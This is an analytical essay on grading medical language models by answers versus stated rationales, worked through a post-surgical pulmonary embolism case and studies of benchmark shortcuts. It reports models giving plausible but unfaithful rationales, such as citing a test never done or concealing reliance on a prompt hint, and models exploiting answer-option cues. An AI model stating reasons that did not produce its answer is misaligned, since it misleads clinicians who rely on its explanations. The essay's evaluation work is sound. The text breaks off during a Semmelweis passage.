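# Judging a Language Model's Reasons When the Right Answer Is Known: Outcome Scoring and Rationale Scoring in Medicine and Other High-Stakes Fields

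## Answers, rationales and what it means for a score to be valid

A large language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text and then produces new text. Doctors, lawyers, lenders and engineers now ask such models questions. The right answer to many of these questions is known, because a scan later confirmed the diagnosis or because examiners wrote an answer key. This accepted answer is called the outcome label. The reasons a model states for its answer are called its rationale. There is seldom an answer key for rationales, and experts who all accept the answer may reject one another's justifications for it.

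There are two ways to grade a response. Outcome-only scoring checks only whether the answer matches the label. Rationale scoring, or process scoring, grades the stated reasons, either as a whole or step by step. Rationale scoring costs more and is more open to dispute, so it is worth using only if it gives the people who use the score information that the answer alone does not.

Most tests of medical models have scored only the answer. In *Critique of impure reason*, a review of the field, Sim and Chen (2025) distinguish the "reasoning outcome", the conclusion a system reaches, from its "reasoning behaviour", the flow of logic that leads there, and find that the great majority of work examines the outcome. Researchers usually give models licensing-examination questions from the United States, China, Taiwan or India and mark the answers for accuracy. Educators in the health professions make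 the same distinction. In *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions*, Gordon, Rencic and colleagues (2022) ask anyone who designs a test of clinical reasoning to state whether it treats reasoning as an outcome, a process or both, because a test of diagnostic accuracy doesn't measure the same thing as a test of how a student gathers data.

### How a model comes to state its reasons

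A model can give its reasons before or after its answer. Reasons that come first are called a chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps and then a conclusion. Users can ask for this in the prompt. Developers also train some models, known as large reasoning models, to write long chains before they answer, and Sim and Chen give OpenAI's o1 series as the example that set this direction. Because a model produces each piece of text from the text before it, the steps can affect the answer, but they may not, and some may be wrong. How to interpret these chains is still in dispute. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the science as far from settled, and also recounts how an OpenAI reasoning model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026.

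In the other arrangement, the model answers first, the user asks why, and the model writes an explanation with its answer already in the context. That explanation cannot have helped produce the answer. It may still accurately describe how the model reached it, just as a doctor can truthfully explain a two-second decision afterwards, but the procedure doesn't guarantee this.

### One patient and four rationales

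A licensing examination might include a question about a patient who becomes breathless nine days after hip surgery. One calf is swollen and hurts when the doctor presses along the deep veins. The pulse is 112 beats a minute, the blood pressure is normal and the patient is stable. Examinees must give the next step, and the answer marked correct is CT pulmonary angiography, a scan of the arteries of the lungs.

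The doctor is worried about pulmonary embolism, in which a clot, usually from a leg vein, blocks an artery in the lung. Before ordering a scan, doctors often estimate how likely an embolism is, for example with the Wells score, which adds up points for signs and risk factors. They may also order a D-dimer test, which measures a protein fragment that enters the blood when the body breaks down a clot. A normal result counts against an embolism, but a high one does little to confirm it.

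Suppose that four responses all give the keyed answer, with these rationales:

1. The Wells score is 3 for the leg signs, 1.5 for the pulse and 1.5 for the recent surgery, which makes 6. This is above the threshold of 4, so the patient should have the scan without a D-dimer test.
2. Clinical judgement alone puts the probability of embolism high. A normal D-dimer could not exclude one, so the patient should have the scan.
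3. The patient's D-dimer was high, so the patient should have the scan. (The case reports no D-dimer test.)
4. The text is word for word the same as the first. The model, however, settled on the scan because the prompt contained a hint, say a remark that a senior colleague favoured it.

Call them the Wells rationale, the judgement rationale, the invented-test rationale and the hinted rationale.

### Checking the medicine

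Every step of the Wells rationale is correct under British guidance. *Venous thromboembolism*, a summary from NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance for England, lists the same points and recommends an immediate scan for every patient who scores above 4, or interim anticoagulant treatment if the scan has to wait. Only patients who score 4 or below have a D-dimer test first. NICE last reviewed the guideline in May 2026. Small details of the case matter a lot here. The 3 points for leg signs require both swelling and pain on pressing the deep veins. Without the breathlessness, the doctor would suspect only a clot in the leg and would start with an ultrasound there.

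American guidance is more ambiguous. *Guideline for the Evaluation and Management of Acute Pulmonary Embolism* (Creager, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) recommends a scan when the probability of embolism is above 50% or the D-dimer is high, and accepts a normal D-dimer as grounds for not scanning when the probability is below 50%. It also gives two scales for interpreting a Wells score. On the two-level scale, any score above 4 makes embolism "likely". On the three-level scale, a score of 2 to 6 is only "moderate", and a patient at moderate probability would ordinarily have the D-dimer test first. So a score of 6 supports going straight to the scan on the two-level scale but not on the three-level scale.

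The answer key still holds. The Wells score also gives 3 points if the doctor thinks embolism is more likely than any other diagnosis. The Wells rationale omits this item, and a doctor who adds those points gets 9, which is high on either scale. The revised Geneva score, an alternative with no item that depends on the doctor's opinion, gives 5 points for the pulse, 4 for the leg signs and 2 for the surgery, if the operation was under general anaesthesia or for a fracture. The total is then 11, the lowest score in its "high" band.

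The judgement rationale is also well supported. Creager and colleagues list clinical gestalt, a doctor's overall impression, alongside the formal scores as a way to estimate probability. The *EANM guideline for ventilation/perfusion single-photon emission computed tomography (SPECT)*, from Europe's nuclear medicine association, also allows either method. It advises against measuring D-dimer when the probability is high, because the result has no discriminating power there.

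Doctors disagree about that last premise. Creager and colleagues also consider the YEARS rule useful, and YEARS uses a D-dimer test for everyone. Leg signs like this patient's lower the cut-off from 1,000 to 500 μg/L, but the test is still required. In *D-Dimer thresholds for diagnosis of pulmonary embolism based on a single question* (2025), a trial in 13 French emergency departments, doctors also used a D-dimer below an age-adjusted threshold to rule out embolism, even in patients at high probability. None of the patients they cleared and could follow up had a clot in the next three months. This is weaker evidence about the hip patient than it looks, since only 80 of the 1,221 participants had an embolism at the start, and the doctors thought embolism was the most likely diagnosis in fewer than a fifth of participants.

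A little arithmetic shows what the disagreement turns on. To update a probability on a normal test, one converts it to odds and multiplies by the test's negative likelihood ratio, a measure of how strongly a normal result counts against disease:

odds after the test = odds before the test × negative likelihood ratio

The review *How to Combat Over-Testing for Patients Suspected of Pulmonary Embolism* takes this ratio to be 0.01 for D-dimer. A normal result then lowers a probability of 50% to about 1%, 65% to 1.8%, and 80% to 3.8%. Creager and colleagues put the accepted failure rate at 2%. By these figures, the judgement rationale is right if "high" means 80% and wrong if it means 55%, but it gives no number. The ratio of 0.01 may also be too low. In the original YEARS study, according to the same review, doctors scanned 24 patients despite a D-dimer below 500, and three of them had an embolism.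 With a ratio of 0.01, that rate would require a probability of about 93% before the test. Twenty-four hand-picked patients cannot settle the question, but they give a doctor a fair reason to side with the judgement rationale.

### Four properties that come apart

A rationale is sound if its stated facts are true and they support the answer. The invented-test rationale fails only the first condition, because a high D-dimer would be a reason to scan, but the case doesn't report one. "Scan, because the pulse is 112" fails the second condition, because the finding is true but is worth only 1.5 points, which doesn't justify a scan by itself.

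A rationale is plausible if it looks convincing to a reader, and the rationale that cites an invented test is very plausible. *D-dimer Testing in Pulmonary Embolism with a Focus on Potential Pitfalls* lists trauma and haematoma among the many causes of a high D-dimer, and a hip operation involves both. A doctor who knows this would expect a high result nine days after the operation, and so might not check the case to see whether the test was done.

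A rationale is faithful if the reasons it states are the ones that produced the answer. The hinted rationale is sound, since it shares every word with the Wells rationale, but it is unfaithful. Because the two texts are identical, even a reader with medical expertise can't tell them apart. That takes an experiment, such as removing the hint to see whether the answer changes. A faithful rationale can also be unsound. If the model really did pick the scan because of a blood test that never took place, the invented-test rationale faithfully reports a bad reason.

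A contested rationale is one that some qualified experts accept and others reject, though all of them accept the answer. The judgement rationale is an example. A doctor who trusts D-dimer even when the probability of embolism is high may still agree to scan this patient at once, expecting the blood test to come back high after surgery anyway. That doctor could still deny that a normal result "could not exclude" an embolism. (A doctor who applies YEARS to the letter would order the blood test first, and so disputes the answer key as well.) The invented-test rationale is not contested, because experts would unanimously reject it once they had checked the case.

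### What the scores record

The grader is the person or model that scores a response. Under outcome-only scoring, the grader needs only the answer and the label. All four responses name the scan, so all four get full marks. A more careful grader could not improve on this, because the rationale doesn't affect the score.

A grader might score a rationale by comparing it with a reference rationale, which is one written by an expert, or by using a rubric, which is a list of criteria to mark as met or not met. A rubric might have three criteria: the rationale cites only findings that appear in the case, it gives the Wells score as 6 and compares this with 4, and it explains why the scan should not wait for a D-dimer test.

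| Rationale | Sound? | Faithful? | Contested? | Outcome-only score | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wells | Yes, on the two-level scale | Suppose so | Slightly, over the choice of scale | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Judgement | Experts differ | Unknown | Yes | 1 of 1 | 2 of 3 |
| Invented test | No | Unknown | No | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Hinted | Yes, on the two-level scale | No | Slightly, over the choice of scale | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |

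The rubric usefully detects the invented test, but the judgement rationale loses a mark for not using the Wells score, although Creager and colleagues allow either method. It would regain that mark if the second criterion read "establishes a high probability, by a score or by clinical judgement". Whoever writes the rubric has therefore taken a side in a medical argument, perhaps without noticing. The hinted rationale gets full marks under both versions of the rubric.

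### Validity and reliability

In educational testing, validity concerns what a score entitles anyone to conclude. The standard account comes from the American psychologist Samuel Messick. His 1989 definition, quoted by the National Assessment Governing Board, describes validity as a judgement of how far evidence and theory support the inferences people draw from test scores and the actions they take on them. The judgement applies to the inference or action, not to the test on its own. Messick (1990), in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, adds that validity is "a matter of degree, not all or none", and that new findings can strengthen or undermine it. The professional standards for testing in the United States define validity in much the same way. *Living in a Post Validity World* (2021) notes how simple their 21-word definition looks, given how long specialists have argued over it.

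Gordon and colleagues found that the older idea that a test is either valid or not is still common in research on clinical reasoning. Few of the papers they reviewed offered explicit evidence of validity. They say that evidence supporting one use of a test does not carry over to another. For example, evidence that an exam can identify medical students fit to pass a paediatrics placement would not justify using the same exam to license paediatricians.

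The validity of the four full marks depends on how the hospital wants to use them. They are some evidence, though not much, that the model picks the keyed step in cases like this one. They are no evidence that doctors can rely on the model's explanations, since one of the explanations includes a test that nobody did. For the hinted response, the conclusion that the model would have chosen the scan without prompting is false if the hint alone led to the answer.

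Rationale scores have to meet the same demand. Gordon and colleagues set out five kinds of evidence, adapted from Messick, and each has a plain counterpart here:

- Content: whether the cases and criteria cover the reasoning that matters, which a rubric built around the Wells score alone does not.
- Response process: whether graders apply the criteria as their author meant them. With a model there is the added worry that the text under examination had no part in producing the answer.
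- Internal structure: whether the parts of the score behave consistently, across cases and across graders.
- Relationship to other variables: whether the score tracks something outside itself, such as performance on new patients. If the outcome score already predicts that performance, what counts is the improvement in prediction when the rationale score joins it, which is its incremental validity.
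- Consequences: whether the decisions that people base on the score turn out to be justified.

Reliability belongs under the third of these headings. It is a score's freedom from random error, and for rationales it mostly means that graders working independently give the same text the same mark. Gordon and colleagues treat it as one piece of evidence for validity, but it is easy to mistake for the whole. Two graders who apply the three-criterion rubric with care will both award 3, 2, 0 and 3, which gives top marks to a rationale that had nothing to do with the answer. If the score is meant to show why the model chose the scan, their agreement doesn't make it any more valid. Outcome-only scoring is even more reliable, because a computer matching an answer to a key gives the same result every time.

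Low agreement is harder to interpret. It may be due to a tired grader or a vague criterion, in which case better instructions will help. But two emergency doctors may well mark the judgement rationale differently even after reading it with equal care, if one trusts a normal D-dimer when pretest probability is high and the other does not. A stricter rubric would make their marks more similar without resolving their disagreement about the D-dimer.

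## What a correct answer shows about the reasoning behind it

A correct answer is evidence that the reasons behind it were sound, much as a normal D-dimer is evidence that a patient has no clot. This evidence is weaker when bad reasons often lead to the right answer too. We can calculate its strength with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new information.

Suppose that 70% of a model's rationales are sound. When the rationale is sound, the answer is right 95% of the time, and when it is unsound, 40% of the time. Out of 1,000 responses, 700 then have sound rationales, and 665 of those reach the right answer. Of the 300 with unsound rationales, 120 reach it too. That makes 785 correct answers, of which 665 rest on sound reasons:

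(0.70 × 0.95) ÷ (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.40) = 0.665 ÷ 0.785 = 84.7%

A grader who learns only that the answer is right should therefore go from 70% confidence in the rationale to about 85%.

Suppose the test also contains cues to the right answer. The longest option might usually be correct, or a phrase in the question might always go with one disease. If unsound reasoning that relies on these cues reaches the right answer 80% of the time instead of 40%, and nothing else changes, accuracy rises from 78.5% to 90.5%, while the share of correct answers with sound reasons behind them falls to 73.5%. The model reasons exactly as well as before, but each correct answer is now weaker evidence of sound reasoning.

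The cues lower the likelihood ratio, the same kind of quantity that determined how informative the D-dimer result was. Here the ratio is the share of sound rationales that come with a correct answer divided by the same share for unsound rationales. It is about 2.4 without the cues and 1.2 with them. At a ratio of 1, the answer would give no information about the reasoning. Multiple-choice tests limit the ratio. A blind guess among five options is right 20% of the time, so the ratio can't exceed 5 unless bad reasoning does worse than guessing. The ratio can be much higher for an open question, where a guesser has thousands of diagnoses to choose from.

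Nobody can read the 73.5% off the score. Take a second model with 90% sound rationales, the same 95% hit rate for those, and a 50% hit rate for the rest. It would also score 90.5%, but 94.5% of its correct answers would rest on sound reasons. To tell the two models apart, an evaluator has to read the rationales or change the questions. (Even then, the sums assume that the rationales are faithful, which takes a separate experiment to check.)

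### The case for scoring only the answer

A hospital might reply that it doesn't need to tell the two models apart, because they are right equally often. The philosopher Alex John London defended something close to this in 2019, when he argued against requiring medical AI to explain itself. He was writing about systems that classify images or predict events from patient records, and his target was a rule about which systems to use, not a way of marking them. Turned into a case for outcome-only scoring, the argument needs five premises:

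1. Patients gain from right recommendations and suffer from wrong ones, however the adviser arrived at them.
2. Medicine rightly relies on treatments that work for unknown reasons.
3. Convincing explanations in medicine have often turned out false, and some have led doctors to harm patients.
4. Evaluators can measure accuracy directly.
5. A model's stated reasons add nothing useful to its measured accuracy.

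London argues well for the first four. Because a less accurate diagnostic tool means avoidable illness and death, he calls a blanket preference for simpler, more transparent models a "lethal prejudice". Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have given lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. Their own judgement is often no more transparent. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for a patient's age or other illnesses may be going beyond what the trials tested, based on associations the doctor couldn't fully explain.

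A grader who marked rationales against the accepted theory of the time would have given full marks to the reasoning behind two harmful breast cancer treatments. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because, in theory, removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong. Doctors also relied on a theory about how drugs act when they treated end-stage breast cancer with high-dose chemotherapy and bone marrow transplants.

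But the first four premises support only the claim that a hospital may use an accurate system without understanding it. The claim that a model's stated reasons are worthless needs the fifth premise, and the best support for that premise comes from critics of the tools meant to explain black-box models. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that, despite common hopes, the methods of the time were unlikely to earn clinicians' trust, make decisions transparent or reduce bias when the decision concerns an individual patient.

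One such method is the heat map, which highlights the parts of a scan that influenced a model's reading. In 2022, Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reported on research that had similarly discouraging results for heat maps, and warned that clinicians could come to trust opaque tools too much.

Ghassemi and colleagues' doubts apply only partly to written rationales. A patch of colour over the left lung asserts very little, so there is little in it to check. But if a written rationale says "The patient's D-dimer was high" when nobody did the test, a doctor with the case notes can see the error. The doubts still apply to rationales that a reader can't check or that had no part in producing the answer, but they don't show that checking the rest is pointless.

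Aspirin is also an imperfect comparison because, unlike a tablet, a model's answer comes with stated reasons, and doctors read them. If the leaflet in an aspirin packet described a false mechanism, the tablet would relieve pain just as well, but a doctor who relied on the leaflet to choose a different drug for the next patient might make a serious mistake.

The fourth premise causes more trouble for outcome-only scoring as people practise it. London wants careful empirical validation, and his model for that is the randomised trial, which measures what happens to patients. But most outcome-only scoring of medical models checks answers against an examination key, so someone who accepts London's whole argument should be unhappy with that too.

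### Shortcuts and changed cases

The obvious objection to premise 5 is that a shortcut works only as long as the cue and the answer go together. In a well-known medical example from machine learning, researchers trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it outperformed the alternatives. It also ranked patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients. This was true in the records because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment lowered their death rate. A hospital that used the ranking to decide who could go without intensive care would have withheld the treatment that made the ranking accurate.

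In the earlier example, the accuracy of the model that scored 90.5% with the help of cues falls to 78.5% on patients whose records contain none. If the cues are present but point to wrong answers, so that unsound reasoning is right only 10% of the time, its accuracy falls to 69.5%. The second model had the same score on the original test but relied on cues much less, so it can't lose nearly as much. Even if every one of its unsound rationales led to a wrong answer, it would still score 85.5%.

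*Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026) measured how strong the cues are in real examinations. It used 839 four-option questions from the January 2026 examinations that admit Spanish doctors, nurses, psychologists and pharmacists to specialist training. Always picking the longest option gets 34.6% right, compared with 25% for guessing. A statistical classifier with eleven surface features did no better.

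They found no clear sign that language models were exploiting the cue. After adjusting for how hard people found each question, the odds of a correct model answer were, if anything, slightly lower where the classifier succeeded (odds ratio 0.87, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 1.04). This is mildly reassuring, but only about crude features such as length. The classifier couldn't detect a link between a particular phrase and a disease, or a question that resembled one in a model's training data.

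Removing something that the answer depends on is a more direct test. *Nature Medicine* published a set of such tests in June 2026, and *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) is apparently the preprint. It describes tests of models from OpenAI, Google and other developers on medical image questions, many from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). In one test, the researchers chose NEJM questions that nobody should be able to answer without the image, then withheld it. In another, they kept the right option but replaced the wrong ones with other plausible options. The figures are percentages of correct answers on these image-dependent questions, where guessing gives 20%.

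| Model | Image and text | Text only | Text only, all four wrong options replaced | Image and text, all four wrong options replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3 | 37.7 | 20.0 | 90.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4 | 37.1 | 17.1 | 92.6 |
| o3 | 61.7 | 37.7 | 20.0 | 89.1 |
| o4-mini | 58.9 | 33.7 | 17.1 | 85.1 |
| GPT-4o | 46.3 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 84.0 |

GPT-5 got 37.7% of these questions right without the image they depend on. GPT-4o scored far below chance because it often refused to answer, as a doctor would want. When the wrong options were replaced with new ones (third column), the other models' accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. A model that had simply memorised the right answer should still have found it, so the useful information seems to have been in the original wrong options, or in how they compared with the right one.

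The 37.7% is close to a direct measurement of how often reasoning that can't be sound still reaches the right answer, a rate the opening example only assumed. It also allows a rough estimate for when GPT-5 does have the image. Suppose the model either reads the image properly and is right 95% of the time, or falls back on the text and is right 37.7% of the time. To score 66.3% overall, it would have to read the image properly on about half the questions. About 72% of its correct answers would then rest on a proper reading, and the others, more than a quarter, would lack the support their rationales claimed. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because real responses surely mix the two.

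The researchers also kept the text of each question but swapped the image for one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%, while GPT-4o's rose from only 36.7% to 41.7%. The researchers interpret the falls as a sign that models had learned to pair certain images with certain answers, but acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read. Without a group of doctors answering both versions, it is hard to say how much of the fall was due to harder images.

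None of these tests required reading a rationale. The researchers changed the questions and marked the answers, so they were still using outcome-only scoring, but with better questions. A defender of outcome-only scoring can therefore accept the objection about shortcuts and ask for harder tests. In the opening example, if better questions reduced how often unsound reasoning reached the right answer to 20%, the share of correct answers with sound reasons would rise from 84.7% to 91.7%.

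This is a good reply when evaluators can guess which cue a model might be using and can build cases without it. Here, they could withhold the images because they already suspected that models were ignoring them. With the pneumonia network, someone had to notice the problem with the asthma patients before anyone could test for it. A rationale that cites the wrong thing can give that first warning, if the model really relied on what it cites. Whether rationale scores predict how a model does on new cases is an empirical question that the stress tests don't settle.

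### Reading the reasons behind correct answers

The other way to tell the two imaginary models apart is to have experts read what they wrote. The best-known attempt is now mainly of historical interest because it tested GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could accept images. In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave the model 207 questions from the NEJM's Image Challenge, a diagnostic quiz with five options per question. They prompted it to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge, and then reason step by step to an answer. Nine physicians, each from a different specialty, marked the three parts separately, with access to the official answer and explanation.

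GPT-4V chose the right option 81.6% of the time. The physicians scored 77.8% from memory and 95.2% when they could look things up. Yet 35.5% of the model's correct answers (about 60 of 169) came with at least one flawed part. The image description was flawed in 27.2% of correct answers, the step-by-step reasoning in 12.4% and the medical knowledge in 8.9%, with some answers flawed in more than one way.

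Some flaws mattered much more than others. In one case the model correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis from several pieces of evidence, but didn't realise that two skin lesions, photographed from different angles, came from the same disease. The evidence could support the diagnosis despite that mistake. In another case the model chose the correct eye condition without giving a good reason to exclude Argyll Robertson pupil, which looks similar but has a very different cause, so its answer was partly luck. The marking scheme had a "partially correct" grade for minor gaps, and if the 35.5% includes those, many of the flaws may have been harmless.

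There is also reason to think the physicians missed some flaws. Across the nine specialties, physicians who did better on the questions tended to find more flaws in the model's rationales (a rank correlation of 0.92). This could be because weaker physicians overlooked errors, but with one physician per specialty, it could also reflect differences in the material. When Jin and colleagues had further physicians mark the 34 internal medicine cases, agreement was moderate for descriptions of the image (a Cohen's kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and better for reasoning (0.70).

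In Jin and colleagues' data, between 11.6% and 13.0% of the medical knowledge sections contained errors overall, compared with 8.9% when the answer was right. Learning that the answer was right should therefore have raised a grader's confidence that the knowledge section was free of errors from about 88% to 91%. That corresponds to a likelihood ratio of around 1.4, well below the 2.4 in the opening example. The exact value is uncertain because it rests on a couple of dozen flawed sections, but a correct answer was evidently only a weak sign that the knowledge section was sound.

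García-Hidalgo and colleagues report a far better result for a newer model. GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting answered 94.8% of the Spanish questions correctly, and the researchers had Claude Opus, a model from another company, assess the explanations for 238 of its correct answers. Opus rated 220 of them (92.4%) "faithful", 15 partly faithful and 2 unfaithful, and could not verify the remaining one. Only 2 of the 238 explanations contained a false statement.

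If both figures simply measured soundness, the share of correct answers with good reasons would have risen from about 65% to 92% in two years. Part of that rise is probably real, since the newer model is much stronger. But most of the Spanish questions have no image, and GPT-4V went wrong most often on images. The graders also differ. Jin and colleagues used specialists, whereas no clinician has checked the labels in the Spanish audit. The audit's rubric addresses a physician examiner, although three of the four examinations are for other professions.

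A second Claude model, Sonnet, agreed only moderately with Opus about faithfulness (kappa = 0.42). Kappa tends to be low when nearly everything falls into one category, so this is less serious than it looks. The label "faithful" is also misleading, because a judge can't establish faithfulness from the text alone, as García-Hidalgo and colleagues acknowledge. At best, it means here that the explanation supports the answer.

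The audit also sorted the explanations by the kind of reasoning they displayed. Opus classified 59% as recall of facts, 35% as clinical reasoning, 5% as elimination of the other options, and a single explanation as a test-taking trick. On the medical examination, clinical reasoning was the most common kind, at 62%. When a question needs only recall, a correct answer is good evidence that the model knows the fact but poor evidence about its reasoning, because the question required hardly any.

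In the same study, García-Hidalgo and colleagues simulated the results they would expect if the models were simply very strong candidates, who find the same questions hard as other people do, only less so. The simulation accounted for the models being nearly always right. It predicted about 51 questions that all twelve model configurations would answer correctly but fewer than half of the human candidates would. The actual number was 147. The correlation between how hard the questions were for people and for the models was 0.40, compared with a predicted 0.63.

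Examiners have learned from human candidates what a right answer to a hard question usually indicates, but that experience doesn't transfer to language models, because different questions are hard for them. This difference doesn't show that the models reason badly. A model trained on every pharmacology textbook, for example, may easily get an obscure dosage right because it has learned the material.

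### Final diagnoses and the steps before them

A third approach is to score each intermediate step of a case as a separate question. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 29 published cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. For each case, a model first selected the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. It then answered questions about tests, the final diagnosis and treatment, and received more information about the patient along the way. Medical students marked the answers against the manual's key.

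*AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, Mass General Brigham's summary of the study by Rao and colleagues, many of whom work there, reports that every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time but failed on the differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. The researchers conclude that models "collapse prematurely" onto single answers where a doctor would keep several possibilities open, and that benchmarks which reward only the final answer encourage this.

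The 80% figure is weaker evidence against outcome-only scoring than it appears, because it largely reflects how the responses were marked. A response counted as fully correct only if it selected every right option and no wrong ones. If a question offers ten possible conditions and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all ten right only about 20% of the time and so "fail" about 80% of such questions. This problem is much smaller for a question with one right diagnosis.

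The study's own composite score confirms that the models did better on differentials than the failure rate suggests. The score, called PrIME-LLM, comes from a radar chart with one spoke for each of five question types. Rao and colleagues plot a model's accuracy on each spoke and divide the area of the resulting polygon by the area that a perfect model would cover. If the accuracies, in order around the chart, are a, b, c, d and e, the score works out as:

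PrIME-LLM = (ab + bc + cd + de + ea) ÷ 5

A model with an accuracy of 0.2 on differentials and perfect accuracy on everything else would score (0.2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.2) ÷ 5, or 0.68. Grok 4 scored 0.78, which requires an accuracy of at least 0.45 on differentials even with no mistakes elsewhere. The accuracy figures therefore seem to include credit for partly correct lists, which the failure rate does not. In the study's regression, accuracy on differentials is about 21 percentage points below accuracy on final diagnoses, which is a real weakness but a much smaller one than the headline implies.

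The failure rate also cannot show whether models settle on an answer too early. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a model that listed every disease it could think of would fail, and so would one that listed a single disease. Someone would have to read the lists to tell which mistake was more common.

Rao and colleagues also present PrIME-LLM as more revealing than plain accuracy because its scores are more spread out, ranging from 0.64 to 0.78, while accuracy ranges from 0.81 to 0.90. Most of the extra spread comes from how the score is calculated. A model with the same accuracy at every stage gets the square of that accuracy as its score, and the squares of 0.81 and 0.90 are 0.66 and 0.81. The models also rank in almost the same order on both measures, with a rank correlation of 0.98, so the composite score adds very little to accuracy for anyone choosing between models.

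The study establishes that a correct final diagnosis is a poor guide to how a model handled the earlier stages. It gives weaker evidence about the reasons for the final diagnosis, because the researchers gave each model the next batch of findings whether or not its differential diagnosis was right. A doctor who leaves out a rare condition on the first day, then names the disease correctly once the laboratory results arrive, may have reasoned well about those results.

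### Newer models

Defenders of current models can fairly object that much of this evidence comes from older ones. GPT-4V dates from 2023, and several of the 21 models in the JAMA Network Open study, such as Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Opus, were already old when the study appeared in April 2026. Newer releases in that study generally scored higher than older ones from the same company.

Rao and colleagues also left the reasoning setting off wherever a model had one, because they wanted to assess the base models. That is a strange way to study clinical reasoning, and they describe the results as a baseline rather than the best the models could do. Models that their developers had optimised for reasoning still scored higher, with an average PrIME-LLM score of 0.76 against 0.67 for the rest.

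Longer reasoning may not fix the problems with images, though. In *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI*, asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy on two sets of image questions for every model except o4-mini, and raising o3's reasoning effort on a third set brought only small and inconsistent gains. The researchers also read the explanations and found correct answers that came with descriptions of features the image didn't contain, and cases where a model misread the image at the start and based later steps on the mistake. They give examples of these failures but no rate, so their audit can't update the 35.5% figure.

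The Spanish study covers newer models, including GPT-5.2 and the Claude 4.5 family, and includes an accidental version of the missing-image test. The researchers' automated system passed on only the text of the nursing and pharmacy questions, so the models answered 34 image questions without the images. The researchers had human candidates' results for 24 of these questions, and the models still got 71.2% right on those 24, compared with 95.1% on questions that had no image. Some of the 24 were probably answerable from the text alone, so the 71.2% can't be treated as a rate of lucky guesses. On the medical examination, where the models received the images, they got 89.9% of the image questions right and 96.6% of the others.

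*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max on altered text. When the researchers introduced contradictions into 40 cases, GPT-5 abandoned a correct judgement in five cases where the other three models kept theirs. All four were equally good at recognising the most urgent problem, and altering the story rarely changed those answers. The weakness seems specific to a model and a type of pressure, so it is difficult to predict from an overall score.

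The most worrying recent result comes from scoring answers alone, without reading the rationales. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested the consumer health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers presented each one under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 responses. In true emergencies, the service recommended care that was not urgent enough 52% of the time, including for patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Finding these errors required realistic cases, systematic variation and an answer key that clinicians were willing to defend.

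## When experts agree on the answer and disagree about the reasons

Clinicians who would all defend the same answer key may still be unable to write a key to the reasons. At least five things can cause this:

1. Several routes to the answer are valid. For the hip patient, both the Wells score and clinical judgement can justify the scan, and a doctor who trusts only one of them may mark the other down.
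2. Nobody knows the mechanism. Psychiatrists who all prescribe lithium can still disagree about how it works.
3. The experts hold rival theories. In the 1840s, some doctors blamed hospital fevers on bad air and others on contagion. They could recommend the same precaution and explain it in incompatible ways.
4. The case leaves out a fact. The hip patient's notes don't say whether the surgeons used general anaesthesia or were treating a fracture. A doctor who assumes either one gets 11 on the revised Geneva score, which is high. A doctor who assumes neither gets 9, which isn't. Both may still order the scan.
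5. One side has made a mistake. A doctor who gives recent surgery 1 point on the Wells score instead of 1.5 gets a total of 5.5. That is still above 4, so the doctor orders the right scan on the strength of a wrong sum.

Only the mistake clearly deserves a lower mark. If the case leaves out a fact, its author should add it, or the grader should accept any rationale that states its assumption. If several routes are valid, the grader should accept them all. If the mechanism is unknown or the theories compete, the grader can ask for evidence that the treatment works and leave the theory open. However, a grader can't tell the cause of a disagreement from the marks alone, because in all five situations one expert marks the rationale as acceptable and another doesn't.

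### Semmelweis and the chlorine wash

Real disputes often have several of these causes at once. In July 1846 Ignaz Semmelweis, a Hungarian doctor, became an assistant in the First Clinic of the Vienna General Hospital's maternity division. Childbed fever, which could kill a healthy woman within days of giving birth, was far more common there than in the Second Clinic. Doctors and medical students worked in the First Clinic and midwives in the Second, and the day a woman arrived mostly determined which clinic admitted her.

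Semmelweis changed the position in which women gave birth and asked the priest to stop ringing his bell on the way to the dying. Neither change made any difference. Then in March 1847 his colleague Jakob Kolletschka, a pathologist, died after a student's scalpel cut him during an autopsy. His body showed much the same damage as those of the women who had died of the fever. According to *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, Semmelweis also drew on the fact that pupil midwives, unlike medical students, did not attend autopsies. He concluded that "cadaverous particles" on doctors' hands caused the fever, and in mid-May he made everyone in the First Clinic wash in a chlorine solution after autopsies.

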